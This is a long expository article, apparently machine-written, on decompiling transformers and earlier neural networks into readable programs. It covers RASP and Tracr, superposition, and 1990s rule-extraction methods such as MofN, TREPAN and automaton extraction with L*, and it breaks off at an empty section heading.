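# Decompiling Transformers into Human-Readable, Executable Programs

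## What it means to turn a network back into a program

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. During training, an optimization algorithm changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained weights and the architecture (the fixed pattern of multiplications and additions that uses them) determine the network's output for every possible input, but a person reading them can tell almost nothing about how the network computes it. Decompiling a network means translating its weights into a program, in Python or a similar language, that computes the same function in steps a person can follow.

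The word "decompile" comes from software engineering. A compiler translates source code into the binary instructions that a processor executes, and a decompiler attempts the reverse. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network to a compiled program: the weights correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor, and the activations (the intermediate numbers between input and output) to the contents of memory. But unlike an ordinary binary, a trained network never had source code, as the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out. Training goes straight from an objective to parameters, so there may be no short program to find.

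### How a transformer processes a short input

Current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described their design in a form that much of the work on decompilation has since adopted. The input is a row of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and in the classic design the model adds a second vector for the token's position. Each position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

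Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and these heads are the only parts that move information between positions. For position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights add up to 1, and the head brings back a correspondingly weighted mixture of what it reads at those positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. With $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, one attention layer and one MLP compute

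$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i} a^{h}_{ij}\,V_h\,x_j, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = y_i + \mathrm{MLP}(y_i),$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and the matrix $V_h$ determines what head $h$ copies. The attention weights come from comparing a "query" vector computed at $i$ with a "key" vector computed at $j$: the larger their dot product, the larger the weight. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token. (Most transformers also rescale the vectors before each layer, a step called layer normalization, which the equations leave out.)

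*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to transformer layers, into transformer weights. One small compiled network computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Its residual stream has 14 numbers per position, 12 that encode the input and two slots that hold results. Given a start marker followed by x, a, c, x, the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. The first MLP writes a 1 into one result slot wherever the token is x. Then a single head in the second attention layer attends equally to the letters up to and including the current one, and writes the average of that slot into the other.

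| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | x | a | c | x |
| "Is it x?" (after the first MLP) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction of x so far (after the second attention layer) | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A recurrent network reads its input one element at a time and carries forward a single hidden state. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) write this state as $h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i)$ and the output as $y_i = g(h_i)$. The network has no attention heads to retrieve earlier elements, so $h$ must hold any information it will need later.

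### What an executable copy lacks

Decompilation is trivial if the program only has to run and match the network. A programmer can paste the weights into a Python file and add some matrix arithmetic. The resulting program reproduces the network exactly, but it is just as hard to understand.

A higher-level language does not solve this by itself. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) proved in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that a GPT-2-type transformer has an exactly equivalent program in a dialect of RASP, given a simplifying assumption about layer normalization. For a four-layer network trained to find the most frequent character in a string, the exact program has 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then pruned whatever had little effect on the output, which left three easily understood lines that count how often each character appears and output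 the one with the highest count.

Pruning can cost some faithfulness, meaning how closely the program reproduces the network's behavior. The usual measure is match accuracy, the share of test inputs on which program $P$ and network $N$ agree:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[P(x_k)=N(x_k)\right].$$

Huang and colleagues count an input as a match only if the program and the network agree at every position on which the network was trained. But they require matches on only 90 percent of inputs to call a program faithful.

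Solving the task is a different test from matching the network. Michaud and colleagues, who extract Python from recurrent networks, count a success when the program solves the task with 100 percent accuracy. The two tests nearly coincide on their benchmark because they had already discarded every task on which the network itself fell short of 100 percent. The tests differ when the network makes mistakes. For example, a network might sort lists correctly except when a number occurs twice. A fully faithful program would reproduce this bug. A textbook sorting routine would solve the task perfectly, but if 5 percent of the test lists contained such a repeat, its match accuracy would be 95 percent.

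Readability has no comparable formula. Counting lines is a rough stand-in, but a short program is still unreadable if nobody knows what its variables stand for. Olah gives the example of `y = x + 5`, which a reader can't interpret without knowing what x and y represent. The compiler assigned meanings to the slots in the compiled network above, but training does not do this. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior, so there is no particular reason for any single number in the stream to mean anything. Michaud and colleagues met the same problem in recurrent networks, whose weights typically look random even when the algorithm they implement is simple.

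Brevity and meaning can come apart even in a successful case. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a network that sorts integers is short, yet one of its steps matched nothing in their library of standard operations. They had to work out what it did by looking at sample inputs and outputs. (It keeps the largest entry of a vector and clears the rest.)

How much each test matters depends on what the program is for. One purpose is auditing. Elhage and colleagues observe that developers still discover unknown and sometimes harmful behaviors in large models years after training, and hope that reverse engineering could expose them earlier. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) also say that transformers are hard to audit and debug, and show in *Learning Transformer Programs* that once a network exists as Python, one can step through it with an ordinary debugger. Above all, an auditor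 needs the program to reproduce the network's behavior faithfully, including its bugs, because a tidied program that omits a rare bad behavior would be misleading.

A second purpose is to find out what the network has learned. Machine-learned algorithms now beat human-designed ones on many tasks, and a mathematician who wanted to understand such an algorithm could accept a few mismatches between the program and the network if the program made the main idea clear. Others want to run the program instead of the network, since discrete code is exact and can be formally verified. For them, solving the task correctly probably matters more than reproducing the network's mistakes.

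### Programs, circuits and descriptions in words

Most research in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer networks, does not produce programs. Its best-known product is the circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for one behavior. Researchers typically find a circuit by deleting connections until only those the behavior depends on are left.

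Copying a string with no repeated characters shows how a circuit differs from a program. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted for this task labels each position with the character just before it, finds the position whose label matches the current character, and outputs the character there. If the string is "cab" and the copy so far reads "c", the program looks for the position preceded by "c" and finds "a". The instructions are the same for any string length. A circuit for the same behavior has to connect the prediction to every position, because the relevant pair of characters could be anywhere, so a longer string needs a larger circuit. Circuits also show which pathways matter but don't determine what operation each component performs. Circuits and programs are still closely related, and Huang and colleagues adapted their pruning method from circuit discovery.

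A description in words is easier to read than either. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) traces the approach to a 2023 project in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron of GPT-2 XL, based on text samples that strongly activated it. Such descriptions can be vague, and they can't be run. Hayes, Li and Andreas argue for code for this reason in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026). They had a language model write Python functions that predict, from the text alone, where each attention head attends, and then replaced the heads' attention patterns with the functions' predictions. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three language models this way raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by an average of about 16 percent in the best case.

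A verbal description could not be tested this way, but passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems. In TinyLlama, one of the models, deleting the same heads did about as little damage as replacing them until roughly a quarter of them were gone. Substitution is therefore informative only for heads that the model needs. The functions also cover only where a head attends, and the original weights still determine what it copies.

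### Three origins of a network

The difficulty of decompiling a network depends heavily on where its weights came from. Some networks are compiled from a known program, as with Tracr. These are good test cases because the decompiler's output can be compared with the original program, but they are also unusually easy to read because the compiler gives every variable its own slot. AI models can also write weights, as they did in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) for networks that play the video game Breakout. In the two that played well, only 4 and 6 percent of the weights were set, compared with nearly all of the weights in a network trained by reinforcement learning. AI agents could translate one of the written networks back into Python without running it. Success on compiled or written networks is only weak evidence that a decompiler will work on trained ones, because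 their structure was put there deliberately.

Other networks learn from data, but under constraints that make conversion easy. Friedman and colleagues force each attention head to read specified variables, attend to exactly one position and write its result to a reserved place. After training, a fixed procedure turns the network into Python that behaves identically. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, constrain a transformer similarly, then describe its MLPs using symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit a set of input and output values. In both cases the network learned its own algorithm, so the program can contain an algorithm its makers didn't know. But the constraints must be in place from the start of training, so neither method can convert a standard model that has already been trained.

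The remaining case is networks trained in the ordinary way, without later conversion in mind. Huang and colleagues study small transformers of this kind, each trained on one formal task. The recurrent networks of Michaud and colleagues also belong here, although the researchers searched for the smallest network that could do each task and simplified its weights before extracting anything. Large language models are trained in the ordinary way too, so this is the relevant case for auditing them.

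### Superposition

The main reason for expecting ordinary networks to resist decompilation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is some property of the input, such as "this word is a name". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in a network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them:

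$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored additional features in the same two numbers.

For example, suppose the five features have directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active, its own reading is 1, the readings for its two neighbors are cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the other two are negative. Setting the bias $b$ to −0.31 removes every false reading and leaves the true one at 0.69. But when two features that are not neighbors occur together, their sum points along the direction between them, so the network gives a positive reading for the feature in the middle, which is absent, and none for the two that are present.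 If such coincidences are rare enough, the extra storage is worth the errors.

Neither of the two numbers is a variable in the programmer's sense, because each mixes all five features. A program with one variable per number would reproduce the computation exactly, but its variables would have no clear meaning. Features may have to share space far more in a large transformer. The 2021 *Framework* paper calculates that halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Zhang and colleagues name superposition as a primary obstacle to extracting code from standard transformers, because symbolic regression needs inputs and outputs that each stand for one thing. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their toy result carries over to real networks, and the question is now disputed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks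 Are Already Clean* that the field misread its classic examples. If the superposition hypothesis holds for a given network, anyone decompiling it must find the features' directions before naming variables.

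## Extracting rules from neural networks in the 1990s

Researchers were trying to make trained neural networks readable long before transformers existed. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the effort to the late 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems around neural networks and wrote a routine that extracted rules to explain their conclusions. Most later work tried to extract if-then rules rather than full programs. The networks were small classifiers, often with a single hidden layer.

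In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) sorted the methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. A decompositional method derives rules for each unit from its weights, then combines them into rules for the whole network. A pedagogical method runs the network on many inputs and learns rules that map those inputs to the network's outputs, without using the weights. Eclectic methods mix the two, for example by using the weights to find which inputs matter and then querying the network about those inputs.

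### Reading rules from individual units

Each hidden or output unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the unit's output is close to 1 (on), and otherwise it is close to 0 (off). Decompositional methods usually treat the outputs as exactly 1 or 0, so that each unit becomes a logical condition:

$$\text{unit is on} \iff \sum_i w_i x_i > \theta, \qquad x_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

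*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives the example of a unit with five inputs, whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a threshold of 9. The unit activates if inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, because the weighted sum is then at least 10, whatever the other inputs are. This is one valid rule for the unit. The other two are "1 and 3 on, 5 off" and "1, 2 and 3 on". Early methods found such rules by trying one combination of inputs after another.

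A unit with three weights of 2 and a threshold of 3 needs at least two active inputs to turn on, because one contributes only 2 and two contribute 4. Listing the combinations takes three rules (A and B, A and C, B and C), but the single rule "at least 2 of A, B and C" covers them all. The list grows quickly with the number of inputs, reaching 184,756 rules for "at least 10 of 20".

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed "at least M of these N" patterns in the lists and wrote an algorithm, MofN, that looks for such rules directly. They used it with KBANN, their system for correcting expert knowledge. KBANN translates a set of roughly correct rules into a network with a unit for each concept in the rules. It puts large weights on the connections that the rules require and adds weak connections so that training can bring in other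 inputs. Training adjusts the weights, and MofN turns the trained network back into rules.

Suppose that after training a unit has weights of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 on inputs A, B and C, weights of 0.1 on D and E, and a threshold of 3. MofN then proceeds as follows:

1. Cluster similar weights, merging groups until none are closer than 0.25. This gives {A, B, C} and {D, E}.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average, here 2.0 and 0.1.
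3. Drop groups that don't affect whether the unit is on. D and E add at most 0.2, which is too little to bring a single strong input up to 3, and two strong inputs don't need the help.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when units turn on. In this example the threshold can stay at 3.
5. Write the unit as a weighted rule: it is on if 2.0 times the number of active inputs among A, B and C exceeds 3.
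6. Remove the arithmetic where possible, which leaves "at least 2 of A, B and C".

The third step also drops any group that made no difference on the training examples, even if it could matter on some other input, so the rules approximate the network.

Units with several important groups of inputs produce messier rules. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, a unit is on if 5.1 times the number of active inputs among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. MofN rewrites this as three rules: the unit is on if two of the first group are active, or one of the first group and two of the second, or all three of the second. If removing the arithmetic would take more than five rules, MofN leaves it in.

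One of their test problems was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, from a sequence of 57 nucleotides. The initial rules, taken from the biological literature, recognized none of the 53 promoters in the data. MofN reduced the trained network, which had about 3,000 connections, to nine rules. Towell and Shavlik admit that these are "somewhat murky", but there are far fewer of them than the 322 rules produced by a method that listed combinations. The extracted rules did not use the original conditions about the twist of the DNA helix, and Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that those conditions matter less than the biological theory suggested.

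The rules matched the network on 99 percent of the promoter training examples, and on 93 percent in a second DNA task, which was to find the boundaries of segments that cells cut out when they make proteins. But on the examples that the network got wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10 percent of the time in the promoter task and 31 percent in the other, so a person who read the rules to find the network's mistakes would have missed most of them. In the second task, the rules were more accurate than the network on new examples, probably because MofN had removed weak connections that fitted chance patterns in the training data.

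MofN also depends on KBANN. It can label its rules only because the units had names before training, and it assumes that training roughly preserves their meanings. Hidden units in an ordinary network have no names. Craven adds that such networks often spread a meaningful feature across many hidden units, with each unit contributing to many features. This is closely related to superposition, and it means that an accurate rule for every unit might still explain very little.

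### Learning rules from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) describes TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a predicted class. TREPAN uses the network only as an oracle that answers queries, without examining its hidden units.

TREPAN begins by running the network on its training examples and replacing the true labels with the network's answers. It then grows the tree one node at a time, always expanding the node $n$ with the highest value of

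$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \bigl(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\bigr),$$

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. For example, a node that receives 40 percent of inputs and is right about 90 percent of them has a value of 0.04. A node that receives only 10 percent but is right about half of them has a value of 0.05, so TREPAN would expand it first.

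Ordinary tree-learning algorithms choose the tests near the bottom of a tree badly, because few training examples get that far. TREPAN creates more examples by generating random inputs that satisfy all the tests on the way to a node and labeling them with the network, so that it has at least 1,000 examples for choosing each test. The tests can be M-of-N conditions, which TREPAN finds by starting from the best single condition and adding others as long as they help. It stops splitting a node once it is very likely that nearly all inputs reaching that node belong to one class. Craven and Shavlik also limited the tree to 15 internal nodes (nodes that contain a test).

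Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks and compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns decision trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Fidelity to network | TREPAN internal nodes | C4.5 internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
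| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

Fidelity here is the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer. The trees are small and more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters is not statistically significant. Craven and Shavlik conclude that the trees closely approximate their networks, but the fidelity figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because on two tasks the correct answers matched the network more often than the tree did. On promoters, the network was correct 90.6 percent of the time, while TREPAN's tree agreed with it only 85.7 percent of the time. On the protein-coding task, the figures were 94.1 and 92.4 percent.

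Zhou argues that the field had confused the goal of getting an accurate, readable classifier with the goal of understanding the network. Only the second goal requires fidelity. Rules that outperform the network don't help with that goal, because they don't show how the network works. The argument seems right, and it applies to MofN's success on the second DNA task as much as to TREPAN.

### Finite automata from recurrent networks

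Recurrent networks need a different kind of rule because their output depends on a sequence. The natural choice is a finite automaton, which reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. For example, an automaton that accepts strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row needs four states. Three of them record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth rejects the string once 000 has appeared. An automaton is a much more limited program than the Python that Michaud and colleagues later extracted from recurrent networks, but it is executable and exact. Methods that extract automata fitted none of the taxonomy's three categories well, so Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) added a fourth, compositional, in *Truth will come to light*.

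A recurrent network's hidden state is a vector of continuous numbers, so the network has no obvious list of states. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, observed that these vectors tend to form clusters in a trained network, and conjectured that each automaton state corresponds to one or more clusters. Their algorithm divides the range of each of the $N$ hidden neurons into $q$ equal intervals, which cuts the space into $q^N$ cells. Starting from the network's initial state, it feeds in each possible symbol, notes which cell the network moves to, and continues from every new cell until no more appear. Each visited cell becomes a state, and a standard procedure then merges states that can be combined without changing which strings the automaton accepts. Their illustration uses the "no 000" language and two neurons with three intervals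 each, and the search visits six of the nine cells.

Different values of $q$ can give different automata, and Omlin and Giles chose the smallest one that classified every training string correctly. They trained 25 eight-neuron networks on 1,000 strings from a randomly generated 10-state automaton. On strings of length 1,000, the networks misclassified 4.59 percent on average, because their hidden states become unstable over long inputs. The extracted automata misclassified 0.02 percent. This is an excellent result for recovering the grammar, but it means that the automata disagreed with the networks on at least 4.5 percent of these strings.

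The method does not scale to larger networks. With 50 neurons and only two intervals each, there are more than $10^{15}$ cells. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) ran it on such networks for 1,000 seconds at a time. It never finished, and the partial automata often had over 60,000 states.

Their own method uses L\*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

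With the "no 000" language, L\* first proposes a single state that accepts everything. The string 000 is a counterexample, so L\* then appends endings of that string to shorter strings and makes membership queries about the results.

| String so far | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
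| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

Each distinct row is a state, so the automaton has four states. The row for the string 1 is the same as the row for the empty string, so reading a 1 at the start leaves the automaton in its initial state. L\* fills in the other transitions in the same way and arrives at the correct automaton.

Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), which applies L\* to transformers, explains that L\* needs only polynomial time in the number of states when it can use both membership and equivalence queries. A recurrent network can answer a membership query by classifying the string, but equivalence queries are harder because there is no practical way in general to check whether the network agrees with an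 automaton on every possible string.

Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by building a second automaton from the network's hidden states, which starts with all of them in one cell. The method explores this automaton and L\*'s proposal in parallel until they conflict, then runs the network on the strings in question. If L\*'s proposal is wrong, the string goes back to L\* as a counterexample. If the second automaton is wrong, the method splits one of its cells and restarts the comparison. Every counterexample is therefore a real error in L\*'s proposal, and every state in the final automaton comes from some concrete input. Agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network.

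For each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages, the method recovered the correct automaton in under 2 seconds. For networks with up to 500 hidden values per layer, trained on random 10-state languages, it returned automata within 30 seconds that were over 99 percent accurate, even on strings of length 1,000. Nearly all of these automata had 10 or 11 states, though one had 155.

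The method was more limited on harder languages. No finite automaton can check balanced parentheses at unlimited depth, so an extracted automaton can at best work down to some depth. Each counterexample typically let L\* add one more level, and after 400 seconds the automaton handled eight. With random sampling in place of the hidden states, it handled only two or three. The search also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

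Another network had learned to recognize simple email addresses, with 100 percent accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method discovered that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". The method never found a good automaton for this network. One that it proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training set, and Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton would do. Although the method failed to decompile the network, it was useful for auditing it because it exposed errors that an ordinary test set had missed.

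### Exponential search and its alternatives

Methods that searched for rules by trying combinations of inputs scaled poorly. A rule can require each yes-or-no input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out, so $n$ inputs give $3^n$ combinations, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. Craven notes that decompositional methods have fewer combinations to search, because the sign of a weight shows whether an input can only help turn a unit on or only hinder it. That leaves $2^n$ combinations, about a million for 20 inputs, which is still exponential growth.

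One remedy was to limit rule length. With at most four conditions per rule, 20 inputs allow only 87,441 combinations. But some networks have no valid rules that short, and the limit doesn't guarantee a readable result. Towell and Shavlik report that Saito and Nakano used this limit in 1988 and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

Checking a single candidate rule is also hard. Gallant's method fixed the inputs in the rule, let the others take any value, and calculated the range of possible values at each later unit. Thrun later tightened these ranges with linear programming. Both methods accept only valid rules, but they can also reject valid ones because they treat hidden units as if they varied independently.

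Golea's 1996 analysis suggested that much of this difficulty was unavoidable. As Zhou summarizes it, extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and so is extracting them directly from the data. These results concern the worst case, so methods that accept approximations or exploit regularity in the weights may still be efficient. MofN does both, and its running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of connections per unit. Alexander and Mozer also avoided the exponential search by matching a unit's weights to templates for particular kinds of logical expression. But these methods need weights that fit a simple pattern, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

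Scaling is still a problem. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), which proposes a newer way of extracting logic rules, reports that recent decompositional methods typically scale only to very small networks because the search space grows exponentially. The 1995 taxonomy has lasted better than most of the methods it classified. *NEUROLOGIC* still divides the field into pedagogical and decompositional methods. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a systematic review, lists seven surveys of the field, and several of the later ones use the same three categories or an extension of them.

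Pedagogical methods such as TREPAN avoid this search because they do not examine a network's units, so a larger network only makes each query slower. Craven and Shavlik point out that TREPAN works with any architecture, and could even be used on a nearest-neighbor classifier, which compares each new input with stored examples and has no hidden units. But because TREPAN ignores the units, it would produce the same tree for two networks that gave the same answers for completely different reasons, so the tree is not evidence of how either of them works.

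Querying can also miss rare behavior. When Weiss and colleagues searched for errors in the email network by testing random strings instead of using its hidden states, they found nothing new in 400 seconds. Those samples did not reveal that the network mistakenly accepted "25.net".

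## Writing programs that become transformer weights: RASP and Tracr

Researchers could use finite automata to describe recurrent networks as programs, but they had no comparable model of computation for transformers. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had extracted automata with L\* four years earlier, proposed one in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) and called it RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). Translating weights into RASP requires knowing what each operation looks like as weights, and the easiest way to learn this is to compile a RASP program into weights.

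### RASP's operations

A RASP program works with sequences that have one entry for each input position. It starts with `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. For the string "abaa", `tokens` is a, b, a, a and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3. These two sequences correspond to the token and position vectors that enter the residual stream before the first layer.

Elementwise operations compute each entry of a new sequence from the entries at the same position. For example, `tokens == "a"` gives 1, 0, 1, 1. These operations correspond to MLPs, which also work on each position separately. RASP allows any elementwise function, because a large enough MLP can approximate practically all of them.

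Moving information between positions takes two operations, `select` and `aggregate`. `select` compares every pair of positions and produces a selector, a table of which positions each position attends to. `aggregate` takes a selector and a sequence, and averages the sequence's values over the selected positions. A selector corresponds to a head's attention pattern, and `aggregate` corresponds to the weighted mixture that the head computes. If a position selects only one other, the average is a copy of that position's value.

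RASP also has `selector_width`, which counts how many positions each position selects. A histogram, which labels each token with the number of times it occurs, needs only two lines:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same)
```

On "abaa", the selector has a 1 wherever two letters match, and the counts are the sums of its rows.

| Letter | 1st (a) | 2nd (b) | 3rd (a) | 4th (a) | Count |
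|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (a) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2nd (b) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3rd (a) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4th (a) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

RASP leaves out whatever a transformer can't do. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. A selector can only compare positions in pairs, because an attention score depends on one query and one key. Each `aggregate` needs an attention head in a later layer than everything it depends on. A program for a task therefore gives an upper limit on how many layers and heads the task requires.

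Weiss and colleagues tested these limits by training transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks. On seven of them, the best network reached at least 99.5 percent accuracy. Smaller networks did worse on most tasks. For reversing a string, removing one of the two layers cut average accuracy from 99.9 to 23.1 percent.

The trained networks did not always use the RASP program written for their task. On the histogram task, the trained head's attention pattern closely resembled the selector above. But on sorting, a one-layer network did about as well as the two-layer network that the RASP program required. The one-layer network attended almost evenly to the whole input. It had apparently learned to count how often each token occurred and build the sorted list from the counts, which is possible when the alphabet is small. A decompiler therefore can't assume that a network has learned the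 program a person would write for the same task.

### Compiling the histogram

Weiss and colleagues' own compiler worked out the layers, heads and attention patterns for a program, but it did not produce weights. Tracr does, provided that the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed and that every input begins with a start token. Lindner and colleagues divide the process into six steps, which go as follows for a histogram of up to four letters from the alphabet {a, b}:

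1. Trace the program into a graph with a node for each operation. Here the graph leads from `tokens` to `hist`.
2. Work out which values each variable can take. `hist` can only be a whole number up to 4.
3. Translate each node separately. Elementwise operations become MLPs, and a `select` and `aggregate` pair becomes an attention head. `selector_width` becomes a head followed by an MLP.
4. Assign the pieces to layers, so that each comes after whatever it depends on. Tracr uses simple rules for this and sometimes produces more layers than necessary, but the histogram needs only one attention layer and one MLP.
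5. Give each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserve it through the whole network.
6. Fill in the weight matrices.

A variable with a fixed set of values normally gets one slot per value, with a 1 in the slot for the current value and 0 in the rest. The letter a, for instance, has a 1 in the "a" slot and a 0 in the "b" and "start" slots. A numerical variable gets a single slot. Every position also has a constant slot that always contains 1.

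The selector becomes a query-key matrix, which determines how strongly each position attends to each other position. If the rows stand for the querying position's "a", "b" and constant slots, and the columns for the other position's "start", "a" and "b" slots, the matrix is

$$W_{QK} = 100\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A position that contains the letter a uses the first and third rows, so it gives a score of 100 to every a and to the start token, and 0 to every b. Softmax, the function that converts scores into attention weights, makes each weight proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Each b therefore gets $e^{-100}$ times as much weight as an a, which is practically zero. Ordinary graded attention can thus approximate the all-or-nothing choice in a RASP selector.

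Counting takes an extra trick because attention weights always add up to 1. A head that averaged a sequence of 1s over three matching letters would return 1, and it would also return 1 for a single match. The start token provides a fixed reference. The head reads a 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else, so if a position selects $w$ letters, the average is

$$x = \frac{1}{1+w}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad w = \frac{1}{x}-1.$$

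| Letter | Attends to | Head's output $x$ | Count after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | start and three a's | 1/4 | 3 |
| b | start and one b | 1/2 | 1 |
| a | start and three a's | 1/4 | 3 |
| a | start and three a's | 1/4 | 3 |

The possible values of $x$ are known when Tracr compiles the program, so the MLP can recover the count without dividing. Its first layer detects which range $x$ falls into, and its second layer writes the corresponding count. This gets harder for long inputs because the values get closer together. Counts of 3 and 4 give 0.25 and 0.20, but counts of 99 and 100 give 0.0100 and about 0.0099.

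Without a start token, counting needs a second attention head. One head can always attend to the first letter as a reference, while the other checks whether that letter is itself a match. Trained networks seem to need the second head too. When Weiss and colleagues trained networks on the histogram task without a start token, accuracy averaged 99.9 percent with two heads and 91.9 percent with one.

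In RASP, each position can normally attend to the entire input, while the heads in most language models attend only to the current position and earlier ones. Tracr can compile for either kind of attention, but the choice may change what a program computes. If heads can't attend to later positions, the same two lines give running counts, so "abaa" produces 1, 1, 2, 3.

### Compressing the residual stream

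A compiled network has no superposition because each variable has its own subspace. Lindner and colleagues introduced superposition by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They inserted a single matrix that every layer used to read from and write to the stream, froze all the other weights, and trained the matrix to keep the final output and each layer's output close to those of the original network.

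They first compressed the network that computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions per position as with the original 14, but got worse with fewer than 6. Because they knew what each original dimension meant, they could see what happened to each one in a version with 8. The most important variables, such as the result, mostly still had their own dimensions. The dimensions for the letters a, b and c, which the program doesn't need, disappeared. Those for position numbers were mapped to overlapping directions, which does little harm because only one of them is active at a time.

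This agrees with results from earlier toy networks, which dropped unimportant features and packed rarely active ones together. Lindner and colleagues also found that the compressed network used partly overlapping directions to store the slot for the letter x and the computed variable "is it x?", which carry almost the same information. Those toy networks could not have shown this because their features were unrelated to one another.

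In a second experiment, on a network that sorts numbers, the compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). The compressed network seems to have stored each number's destination as a single number, whereas the original used one slot per possible position. It no longer represented its variables as the compiler had specified, even though training explicitly rewarded it for matching the original at every layer. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for making compiled networks more realistic, because the original program no longer describes the compressed network exactly.

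### What Tracr cannot express

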